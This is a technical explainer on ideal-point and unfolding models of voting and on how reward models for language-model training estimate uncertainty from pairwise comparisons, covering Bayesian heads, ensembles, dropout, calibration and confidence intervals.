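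The first test of the model used a ten-question immigration survey with 2,621 respondents. Its estimates of respondents' positions correlated at 0.94 with those from a standard model, and it predicted 45% of answers correctly, compared with the standard model's 43%. The gains were larger for the strongest answers. It correctly identified 68% of "strongly disagree" responses and 72% of "strongly agree" responses, while the standard model identified 54% and 63%.

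The Supreme Court analysis covered the 203 non-unanimous decisions between Elena Kagan's arrival in 2010 and Antonin Scalia's death in 2016. In a 2015 case about a Maryland tax, the conservatives Scalia and Clarence Thomas and the liberals Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Kagan dissented for unrelated reasons. The standard model gave the case an almost flat curve, which would mean that ideology had almost no effect on the votes, while the unfolding model gave it a peak in the centre. The unfolding model did modestly better in the 45 cases with more than one written dissent, where the average squared error of its predicted probabilities was 0.087, compared with 0.095 for the standard model.

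Fitted to 846 votes from the House of 2019–20, the two models agreed about most of the 438 members. But the standard model put Ocasio-Cortez and her allies Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib among the moderates, while the unfolding model ranked them as the most liberal members. Among Republicans, the models differed most on Thomas Massie and Charles Roy, two strong conservatives who often vote against their party. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that nearly 17% of the votes in that House had a curve that rose and then fell, and that the share in the two chambers since 2007 has ranged from about a tenth to a third.

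The members' true ideal points are unknown, so the new positions can't be checked directly. The main evidence that they are better is that they match the members' reputations and stated reasons for voting, and that the model fits the votes better. The model also gives narrower posterior distributions, but this doesn't show that the positions are right, because the radical member in the example above also had a narrower distribution and a wrong position.

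A second dimension could produce similar votes. In simulations with two ordinary dimensions, the unfolding model still recovered the first one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery accept that the model could err if the second dimension were related to extremity on the first, for instance if party loyalty declined towards the ends. Other researchers have argued that some members rebel to advertise their ideology to voters, and the votes alone can't show why a member rebelled.

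### Stronger reactions at the extremes

Legislators may also differ in how much policy matters to them. Carroll and colleagues gave each legislator a separate value of $w$ in the bell-shaped curve. A legislator with a high value has a narrow curve and seldom votes for the more distant of two outcomes when both are near the legislator's own position. In the four Senates from 1999 to 2007, extreme senators generally had higher values than moderates, although the pattern weakened at the conservative end in the last of these Senates. The Supreme Court showed a similar pattern.

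We can't tell from the votes whether extremists care more about policy or face fewer outside influences, such as local interests. Either way, a model that gives everyone the same $w$ can overestimate how extreme a consistent legislator is, because a legislator who rarely deviates from their policy preferences votes much like one who is far from every midpoint.

Russ Feingold, a Democrat who sometimes joined Republicans against the rest of his party, was an exception. In the Senate of 2005–07 his estimated position was −3.23, far beyond the next most liberal senator, Tom Harkin, at −1.31. But his $w$ was only 0.40, compared with Harkin's 0.92. Giving Feingold Harkin's position lowered the log-likelihood of his votes by only 9 points, while giving him Harkin's $w$ lowered it by 89. His votes are therefore much stronger evidence of his unpredictability than of his distance from Harkin.

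One of those votes was on a tax bill that passed 79 to 9, with Feingold the only Democrat against. The low $w$ made that vote 59 times as likely as Harkin's $w$ would have. The bell-shaped curve predicts nearly even odds for a legislator far from the outcomes, so the model could fit a maverick by placing him far away and treating him as nearly indifferent between them. An unfolding model might instead have explained some of the same votes as objections from the left.

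### Locating a person by comparisons

Most of this also applies to annotators, each of whom may have an ideal kind of reply. For example, there might be three replies to a political question, at −2, 0 and 2, and two equally large groups of annotators with ideal points at −2 and 2. The two groups disagree on every pair. When their choices are pooled, each pair splits 50–50, so all three replies get the same score, even though no annotator is indifferent. More data would only make that shared score more precise.

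One remedy is to estimate each person's ideal point. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, ask how many comparisons this takes when the items have known positions in a space of $n$ dimensions. If a person prefers item $p$ to item $q$, their ideal point lies on $p$'s side of the plane halfway between the two. Each further answer narrows the region where the ideal point can lie.

They assume that answers contain no noise, that the ideal point lies within a distance $R$ of the centre, and that the items in each pair come from a normal distribution with variance $2R^2/n$ in each direction. If the number of comparisons is at least

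$$m \ge C\,\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\left(n\ln\frac{R\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

for some constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ any two people who would give identical answers are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The constant has no stated value, so the formula is more useful for proportions than for planning a study. With $n = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, improving the error from 0.10 to 0.05 takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons. Noisy answers would normally require about four times as many, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

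The guarantee covers people at the edge of the region as well as the centre, but only if the items are suitably spread. If the items are bunched together, nearly all the halfway planes pass close to the centre, and the answers show the direction of a person's taste but not how extreme it is. If the items are too spread out, many planes miss the region and add no information. The analyst also has to choose $R$ in advance. In one dimension, if all the midpoints lie between −1 and 1, people at 2 and 5 give the same answers, and more comparisons with midpoints in that range will not separate them.

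*PAL* (2024), a method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, brought ideal points into reward models. A network maps each reply to a point in space, and in one version the score is higher the closer that point is to the annotator's ideal point. Few annotators make enough comparisons for the model to locate their ideal point separately, so the method represents each person's as a weighted average of a few shared ones. A weighted average can't lie outside the points that go into it, so if someone's tastes are unusual enough to fall outside the shared points, the reply they would like best can't get the highest score.

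### When responses call for a peak

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery recommend an unfolding model when people prefer what is close to their own position but may not see the question as a choice between exactly two options. For example, an ordinary model usually works when legislators see a vote as choosing between a bill and the present law, but it may not when they see it as judging whether the bill is good enough.

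A model of how annotators choose between two replies seldom needs a peaked curve, because with squared distances, the chance of choosing one reply over the other rises steadily along the line of annotators' positions. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply can need a peaked curve, since people on both sides of a dispute may reject a cautious answer. Rubric criteria such as "has an appropriate level of detail" can also need one, because a reply can give too little detail or too much.

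Even when a choice between two replies is straightforward, a person's liking for replies may rise and then fall as they get longer, and a reward model has to be able to represent that rise and fall. Analysts can look for a falling win share among the longest replies, or for items that people at both ends of the scale reject, but only if they have data from both sides of the peak.

An unfolding model seems to lose little accuracy when an ordinary model would do. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 people answering 400 questions under an ordinary model, the two models' estimated positions correlated at 0.999. The unfolding model was slower on the Supreme Court data, taking about 42 minutes instead of the ordinary model's 15. They also knew of no version that handles more than one dimension, which is a serious limitation for replies, since a reply can be too long, too blunt and too technical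 at once.

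## How is uncertainty estimated when a neural network assigns the scores?

A reward model represents a reply with thousands of features instead of a position on one scale. Annotators never compared most of the replies it scores, so those replies have no wins and losses from which to calculate a standard error. Their uncertainty has to be estimated from the features they share with the training data.

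An ordinary reward model outputs a score with no standard error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives two practical ways to add one. Developers can train several models and measure how much their scores differ, or keep one model and treat the weights of its last layer as uncertain. The last-layer method extends Fisher information more directly.

### The linear case

Take the simplest reward model again, in which the score is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot z$ of fixed features $z$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes how such a *Bayesian linear head* produces an uncertainty:

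1. Give each weight in $\theta$ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$.
2. Find the most probable weights by logistic regression on the feature differences $z^+ - z^-$ between chosen and rejected replies, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Add up the information from all the pairs in a matrix $H$, where $p$ is the fitted probability of the annotator's choice:

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

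4. Approximate the remaining uncertainty about the weights by a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$. The uncertainty of a score is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Replacing $z$ with the difference between two replies' features gives the standard error of the gap between their scores. With only one feature, $H$ is the sum of the $p(1-p)$ terms, each multiplied by the squared difference in that feature, plus $\lambda$ for the prior.

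For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and each training pair differs in a single feature, by one unit:

| Feature | Training pairs | Entry in $H$ | Standard error for a one-unit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 400, evenly matched | 100.1 | 0.10 |
| Written in verse | 4, evenly matched | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Insulting | 100, at a gap of 4 | 1.87 | 0.73 |
| Written as a play | None | 0.1 | 3.16 |

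Verse is a rare case, and insults are an extreme case. The figure for plays comes entirely from the prior and would be 31.6 with $\lambda = 0.001$.

A reply can be rare even if each of its features is common. Suppose that in 400 evenly matched pairs, one reply was always one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. The standard error for a reply that differs from the other in the same way is 0.10. For a reply that is one unit longer but one unit less detailed, it is 4.47, because length and detail always increased together in the 400 pairs.

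This is likely to happen often because there are so many features. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 12,288 features, a dataset of 62,000 comparisons has only about five pairs per feature, and $H$ has 151 million entries.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that extrapolation can get the order of two replies wrong. In their example, the better reply's features differ from the worse one's by $(1, 0)$ on every prompt except one, where they differ by $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, the true score gap is 6.9 on each, and annotators compare replies on 50 prompts drawn at random. There is about a 90% chance that the sample misses the exceptional prompt and that annotators choose the better reply all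 50 times. The best fit, under a cap on the size of the weights, then puts all the weight on the first feature and predicts a gap of −6.9 on the exceptional prompt, an error of 13.8.

For those data, the formula with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a standard error of about 3.2 for the odd prompt. The actual error is more than four times as large because the true weight on the second feature is 12, which is almost impossible under the prior. Das and colleagues chose the example to be difficult, but the same could happen with any feature missing from the sample.

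### Leaving out the weights

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the current $\theta$, so developers who keep collecting comparisons have to recompute the whole sum each time they refit the model. Das and colleagues include the factor in the theoretical version of their algorithm but drop it in the practical version so they can update the matrix by adding each new pair. *RewardUQ* also drops it, although its experiments don't collect new comparisons, so computing the factors once would probably have been feasible.

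Without the factor, each pair counts as 1 instead of at most 0.25, so the standard error is half what it should be even for evenly matched replies. Doubling every uncertainty corrects this, but it doesn't correct the standard errors for larger gaps. Ignoring the prior, 100 comparisons give:

| Gap | Standard error with the factor | Without it, after doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
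| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 6.1 |

At a score gap of 4, 100 comparisons carry as much information as about 7 evenly matched ones, but the simplified matrix counts them as 100. It still detects rare cases because it counts the pairs that bear on a feature, but it underestimates the uncertainty in extreme cases.

This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Das and colleagues note that the shortcut doesn't affect their theoretical guarantee, which already includes a worst-case factor $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. That expression equals 57 at a gap of 4, and $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

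The closest experimental test is about choosing which pairs to label. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of choosing them, using three language models and two datasets, with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. One method chose pairs to maximise the determinant of the information matrix, and another did the same but left the factor $p(1-p)$ out of the matrix. Reward models trained on pairs chosen with the factor ranked 500 responses per prompt more accurately and picked better ones from among them. The factor therefore helps to identify informative pairs, but they didn't test whether it makes the estimated uncertainties match the actual errors.

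Even with the factor, the linear head treats the features as fixed and correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative features. If the network gives nearly identical features to two Welsh replies, one fluent and one full of mistakes, then $z_1 - z_2$ is close to zero, and the formula gives a tiny score gap and a tiny standard error, however few Welsh replies the training data contain.

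### Ensembles and dropout

Developers can train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting weights, their sample of the data, or both, and take the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. Training many complete models is expensive, so the members often share most of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring heads on one copy of Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. The heads had 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the whole ensemble took 9.34 GB of storage, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models. Developers can also give each member its own *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added throughout the network.

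Disagreement between heads can reveal epistemic uncertainty because training doesn't change a weight when no data affect it. Suppose three heads start with weights of −1, 0 and 1 for a feature. If no pair involves the feature, the weights stay there, and their standard deviation is 1. If many pairs involve it and annotators are divided, all three weights move towards the same value. *RewardUQ* strengthens this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

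Unanimous choices also make the heads agree, even though such choices set no upper limit on the gap. With no contrary choices and 100 units of training, the gradient-descent formula for a single weight takes heads that start at −1, 0 and 1 to 4.55, 4.57 and 4.60. They agree mostly because all three trained for the same length of time. Giving each head a different sample of the data hardly helps, because the choices in each sample are still unanimous.

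With a prior of $\lambda = 0.1$ for the Bayesian heads, these methods give the following uncertainties for a one-unit difference:

| Method | No pairs | 100 unanimous pairs, fitted gap about 4.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads starting at −1, 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian linear head | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian linear head without $p(1-p)$ | 3.16 | 0.10 |

The members of a real ensemble will disagree more than this about unanimous features because they have many interacting weights. But the calculation is a reason to trust an ensemble more for rare cases than for extreme ones.

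*Dropout* estimates uncertainty with a single network. Each time the network scores a reply, it switches off a random fraction of its internal values, and the spread of the repeated scores is the uncertainty estimate. The method is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but the spread also depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights. In a simple linear score with a dropout rate of 10%, a feature with a value of 1 and a weight of 4 gives a standard deviation of 1.33, regardless of how many comparisons support that weight. A feature that never appeared in training and has a weight of 0 adds no spread. A deep network may behave better, but developers can't assume that dropout will detect unfamiliar replies.

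### Separating out label noise

Ensemble members can each predict a 50% chance that annotators prefer a reply, or half can be confident that it wins and half that it loses. The average prediction is 50% in both cases. If $p_k$ is the probability given by member $k$, the total variance of a choice splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_k}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{label noise}}$$

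| Predictions of four members | Total | Epistemic | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

More comparisons would probably settle the disagreement between the members in the second row, but they would not change the even split in the first row.

Some developers treat a small gap between two replies' scores as a sign that the preference is uncertain. This mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because the gap can be small when annotators split evenly over thousands of comparisons or when the training data included nothing similar to the replies.

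Other reward models treat the score as random and predict a mean and a variance for each reply. The variance is meant to capture label noise, and it pulls the predicted probability that one reply is preferred to another towards 50%. If two replies have means 2 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, the model predicts that the higher-scoring reply is preferred about 73% of the time, instead of the 88% it would predict from the means alone. For an unfamiliar reply, the predicted variance is also an extrapolation and can be just as wrong as the predicted mean.

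Choices between a single pair of replies can't separate a noisy score from a smaller gap. A gap of 0.98 without extra noise gives a win share of 73%, but so can a larger gap with noisier scores. Separating the two requires assumptions about how noise and score depend on the features, much as estimating an annotator's discrimination requires other comparisons.

### Centring the scores

The free constant in reward scores causes trouble when developers compare members of an ensemble. Three members might score two replies to the same prompt like this:

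| Member | Reply A | Reply B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.06 |

The members almost agree about the gap, which is all that the comparisons measure, but reply A's scores alone would suggest that they disagree widely.

*RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty on $(r^+ + r^-)^2$ during training, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are a member's scores for the chosen and rejected replies. The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, and the researchers consider it a crucial step that developers often overlook. But when they tuned the penalty's strength for the ensemble of heads, the best setting was zero for three of the ten base models. The penalty also acts only on training prompts, so the members' scores may still diverge on unfamiliar ones.

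The Bayesian linear head has a version of the same problem. Features that depend only on the prompt are identical for both replies and cancel in $z^+ - z^-$, so the comparisons add nothing to $H$ for them. If $\lambda = 0.1$, one unit of such a feature gives every reply to the prompt an uncertainty of at least 3.16, although the feature has no effect on the gap between two replies' scores. To bound that gap, *RewardUQ* combines the highest plausible score of one reply with the lowest plausible score of the other, which counts this irrelevant uncertainty twice. Calculating the uncertainty of the gap directly from the difference in features avoids the problem.

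Measuring disagreement between the predicted probabilities also removes the constant, but it hides disagreement about extreme cases. If two members predict gaps of 4 and 8, their probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If they predict gaps of −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 17 points, although the gaps are only a quarter as far apart. Measuring the spread of the gaps removes the constant without hiding disagreement about extreme cases.

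### A test of four methods

For *RewardUQ*, the researchers compared four methods under the same conditions:

- a Bayesian linear head
- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads
- an ensemble of 8 adapters
- dropout with 20 random masks, in a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose scores come from how much training changed the probability of each reply

The researchers started from two families of models. They used Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout needed more computing power, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

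The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. They also trained on two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. For the final test they used RewardBench, whose pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Each method produced an interval around every score, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two replies didn't overlap. The main ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident about 4 of its 20 mistakes, its ranking score is

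$$\frac{40}{80 + 0.2 \times 20} - \frac{4}{20 + 0.2 \times 80} = 0.48 - 0.11 = 0.37$$

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better when trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers acknowledge that this score depends on how heavily they chose to weigh confidence against accuracy.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian linear head and the ensemble of heads keep the network's features fixed, and both did much better with a Skywork model than with ordinary Qwen 3. With ordinary Qwen 3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the features during training. The researchers conclude that much of the earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already trained to score replies. But the matrix $H$ includes only the pairs used to fit the last layer, not the 26 million that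 shaped the Skywork features, so the uncertainty computed from it isn't a standard error for everything the model has learned.

The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in the larger models. Smaller models gave more predictions close to 50%, but their predictions further from 50% were also slightly overconfident.

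To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions with similar probabilities and compared each group's average prediction with the share of pairs in which annotators agreed. The average difference was below 0.10 for all four methods when built on the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.01 for these two models and usually below 0.04 across all results, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

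The error for the bounds measures only how far the true share falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always have zero error. A low error is therefore useful only if the bounds are also narrow enough to support confident predictions.

### What average calibration hides

A model can have a low average calibration error and still predict very poorly for rare replies. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, and the model gives one reply in each a 75% chance of winning. In 9,800 ordinary pairs, the true win share is also 75%. In the other 200, which involve an unfamiliar kind of reply, it is 50%. The overall win share is 74.5%, so the measured calibration error is only 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that *RewardUQ* allows when choosing settings. If the true share for the ordinary pairs were 75.5%, the errors would cancel almost completely.

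*RewardUQ* calculates its measures separately for each of RewardBench's four categories and then averages them, so the larger categories don't dominate the result. But none of these categories consists of replies that were rare in the training data. A developer who wants to know how well a model handles Welsh replies, for example, needs to measure calibration on those replies separately, with enough labelled pairs for the result to be meaningful.

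Calibration measured in probabilities is also a weak test of extreme scores. Score gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 correspond to win rates of 99% and 99.9%. A model that predicts one gap when the other is correct has a calibration error of only 0.009, even though its score gap is off by 2.3.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests improving the predictions themselves by training on how confident annotators say they are in each preference. The usual training loss counts a preference as a plain win whether the stated confidence is 51% or 99%. A loss such as the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities keeps this information. It should help where annotators or AI judges can give reliable confidence levels, which is least likely for replies they seldom see.

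### Does disagreement predict error?

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is larger where the scores are more wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with summaries of Reddit posts. They built an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model, giving each a new random final layer and training all of its layers on a random half of the comparisons.

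People's true choice probabilities are unknown, so Gleave and Irving first trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then sampled artificial choices from those probabilities and trained the ensembles on part of the data. They could then compare each ensemble's predictions with known probabilities rather than with noisy labels.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test against human labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall. A model's predicted win shares can therefore be right on average even when disagreement is a weak guide to which predictions are wrong.

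Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train on, but this worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% didn't help either, perhaps because many of those predictions were close to 50% only because annotators disagreed. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar, since all came from the same pretrained model. But they studied only summaries, and they measured disagreement in probabilities, which shrinks the differences between members when the score gap is large.

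*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) examined disagreement between reward models on unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained two reward models from different random starts on preferences generated by a third, which served as the standard of quality. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses that another model had generated to cause high uncertainty. In the second group, responses with greater disagreement tended to be of lower quality.

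This suggests that strong disagreement is a useful warning, while small differences in disagreement mean little. But the test measured the quality of the responses, not the error in their scores, and two models can both correctly give a bad response a low score. The unusual responses were produced by searching for high uncertainty, so the test also provides little evidence about bad responses that both models score highly with low uncertainty.

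The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* disagreed about RewardBench pairs even though they had the same features and training data. The researchers interpret this as meaningful variation in what the heads learned. That may be right, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the heads are wrong more often on the pairs they disagree about more.

### Errors that all members share

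Members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and train on the same comparisons, labelled by the same annotators, so they can share the same errors. If annotators tend to choose confident-sounding replies regardless of accuracy, every member can learn that preference. If the pretrained model's features don't distinguish fluent Welsh from faulty Welsh, heads trained on those fixed features can't either.

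*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a simple model of this for ensembles of AI judges, which works equally well for reward models. The error of member $j$ is

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

where $c$ is the error that all members share and $u_j$ is the member's own. When developers subtract the ensemble's average to measure disagreement, $c$ cancels. If the individual errors are independent, they mostly average out, but the shared error remains in full. With ten members, a typical shared error $\sigma_c$ and a typical individual error $\sigma_u$ give:

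| $\sigma_c$ | $\sigma_u$ | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The ensemble whose members nearly agree has three times the error of the one whose members disagree. With 1,000 members, the error in the second row would fall to 0.03, while the error in the first would stay at 1.00. Gleave and Irving suggested that ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate uncertainty estimates. Ensembles that large would measure disagreement more precisely, but they would still miss any error that all the members shared. Gleave and Irving also suggested pretraining several different language models, which could remove errors that come from a shared base model. This would be far more expensive, and the members could still learn the same mistakes from the annotators.

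*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among annotators to discount uncertain rewards during training. The method assumes that the total uncertainty bounds the error in a reward. This assumption can fail because the ensemble members and the annotators may all agree on a wrong reward.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that scores and disagreement alone can't reveal a shared error that varies from response to response, and that detecting it takes outside evidence or further assumptions. For rare replies, new human choices are the most direct evidence. If all ensemble members predict that one kind of Welsh reply beats another 75% of the time when the true share is 50%, 16 independent choices would put the expected result two standard errors below the prediction. The new annotators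 would need to be able to judge Welsh replies, or their choices could repeat the error.

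## What limits can be put on the true score, and which comparisons would tighten them?

A few independent choices can expose a wrong prediction because they would be improbable if the prediction were right. The same reasoning limits the true score of an item that has never lost, even though its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Suppose a reply wins 20 comparisons out of 20 against one rival, and let $p$ be its true chance of winning each time. The lower limit is the value of $p$ that gives this record a probability of only 5%:

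$$p^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.861 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \ln\frac{0.861}{0.139} \approx 1.82$$

This is a one-sided 95% lower limit, so the method puts the limit above the true gap at most 5% of the time. For 200 wins in 200 comparisons, the limits are 0.985 on the win probability and 4.19 on the gap. After $n$ straight wins, the limit on the gap is roughly $\ln(n/3)$, so a run ten times as long raises it by about 2.3.

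If a response wins every comparison, those comparisons set no upper limit on its true score, so any upper limit comes from an assumption, such as a cap on the scores or a prior.

The limit on the gap also depends on the link function. With a normal curve scaled to match the logistic at a win share of 75%, the 200 wins give a limit of 3.54 instead of 4.19.

Wins over weak opponents barely raise the lower limit on the true score. Ten straight wins over an opponent with a known score of 0 put the lower limit at 1.05. Ten more wins over the same opponent raise it to 1.82, but if those ten are instead over an opponent at −3, it rises only to 1.12, because almost any decent reply would have won them.

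### How the usual intervals behave near the ends

Analysts usually want a range with two ends, and they have several ways to get one:

- A *Wald interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
- A *likelihood interval* contains every gap whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.
- A *bootstrap interval* comes from resampling. The analyst draws a new set of choices at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, refits the model, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.
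- An *exact interval* extends the calculation above to both ends, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each.
- A *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior distribution, which combines the choices with a prior.

These methods nearly agree for an even contest with plenty of data. For a reply that wins 99 or 100 of its 100 comparisons, they give quite different limits on the gap:

| Interval | 99 wins in 100 | 100 wins in 100 |
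|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2.63 to 6.57 | None |
| Likelihood | 3.10 to 7.46 | 3.94 upwards |
| Bootstrap | 3.48 upwards | None |
| Exact | 2.85 to 8.28 | 3.28 upwards |
| Credible, normal prior with standard deviation 2 | 2.88 to 5.71 | 3.24 to 6.84 |
| Credible, normal prior with standard deviation 4 | 3.13 to 7.07 | 3.83 to 11.1 |

The Wald interval is symmetric around the estimate of 4.60, but the single observed loss is much stronger evidence against a gap 2 points lower than against one 2 points higher. The lower gap would imply about seven losses in 100, and the higher gap about one in 700. The likelihood interval therefore extends further above the estimate than below it.

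The likelihood interval is also unreliable for unbeaten items, because the figure of 1.92 comes from a large-sample approximation that fails for them. If the true gap is 3.9, the reply wins all 100 comparisons about 13% of the time, and whenever it does, the interval starts at 3.94 and excludes the true gap.

The bootstrap fails more obviously. With 99 wins and one loss, about 37% of the resamples contain no loss and give an infinite gap, so the interval has no upper limit. With 100 wins and no losses, every resample is identical to the original data, so if the analyst has used a correction to make the score finite, the bootstrap interval around it has zero width.

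A credible interval for an unbeaten reply has both a lower and an upper limit, but the upper limit comes from the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the lower limit by 0.6 and the upper limit by more than 4. An analyst who reports such an interval should therefore also report the prior, and preferably the one-sided limit.

### When the standard error is enough

With many items, each score depends on opponents whose own scores are uncertain, so it isn't obvious that the simple formula for a standard error still works. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that it often does. They suppose that chance decides which pairs people compare, with the same probability for every pair. The error in an item's estimated score is then approximately

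$$\hat{s}_i - s_i \approx \frac{\text{actual wins} - \text{expected wins}}{I_i}$$

where the expected wins are those that the true scores predict against the same opponents, and $I_i$ is the item's information. If an item with information 25 happens to win three more comparisons than expected, its score comes out about 0.12 too high. The error divided by $1/\sqrt{I_i}$ approaches a standard normal distribution, so the usual 95% interval is correct when there are enough items, even if each pair meets only once. The errors of any few items also become nearly independent, which justifies adding their variances to get the variance of a gap.

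For 1,000 items, earlier proofs required comparing each item with about 500 others, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Gao and colleagues' proof requires comparing each item with somewhat more than $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ others, and $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ is about 18 when $n$ is 1,000.

The theorem, like the results of Han and colleagues, requires the range of true scores to stay bounded as items are added. Gao and colleagues can relax the assumption that every pair is equally likely to be compared, but the most likely pair can be at most a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely one. These conditions exclude items whose scores drift ever further from the rest and items that people hardly ever compare, so the theorem supports the standard errors of ordinary items but doesn't cover most of the rare and extreme cases.

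Gao and colleagues' simulations have similar limits. True scores in them ranged from 0 to 2, so even the most lopsided comparison provided 42% as much information as an evenly matched one. The estimates were close to normally distributed with 500 or more items, but with 500 items, each was compared with about 240 others, many more than the theory requires.

They also prove that, with many items, no other estimation method can reliably achieve a smaller total squared error than maximum likelihood. Tighter limits therefore require more informative comparisons or stronger assumptions.

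### Limits on a rank

People often care more about where an item ranks than about its score. Gao and colleagues build a rank interval as follows:

1. Give the item of interest an ordinary 95% interval for its score.
2. Give each of the other items a wider interval, extending slightly more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors each way, so that all of them almost certainly contain the true scores at once.
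3. Count the items whose intervals lie entirely above the first item's interval, and those whose intervals lie entirely below it.
4. If $n_1$ items are above and $n_2$ are below, the rank lies between $n_1+1$ and $n-n_2$.

(The published formula for the first interval multiplies by $\sqrt{I_i}$ where the limit theorem implies dividing by it.)

Rank intervals can be very wide. Suppose 1,000 items have estimated scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, each with a standard error of 0.20. The top item's interval starts at 1.61, and every other item's interval extends 0.74 either side of its estimate. Only the 432 items with estimates below 0.86 have intervals entirely below the top item's, so its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 568th. With 16 times as many comparisons, that range would shrink to 1st to 142nd.

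The proof is for large numbers of items, but researchers also use the method for short lists. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used it to rank ten detectors of wrong answers from language models, and one detector's interval contained only 6th place. They simulated the contests by drawing from each detector's estimated accuracy, with 100 contests for each pair on every combination of model and dataset. Simulating more contests would presumably narrow the intervals without adding any evidence.

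### A test of error rates

Simulations can show how often an interval leads to a false conclusion. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer simulated raters who each tossed a fair coin 50 times to choose between two equally good items. They repeated this 10,000 times for each number of raters. They counted an error when a method's 99% intervals for the two scores didn't overlap, and expected this to happen 1% of the time.

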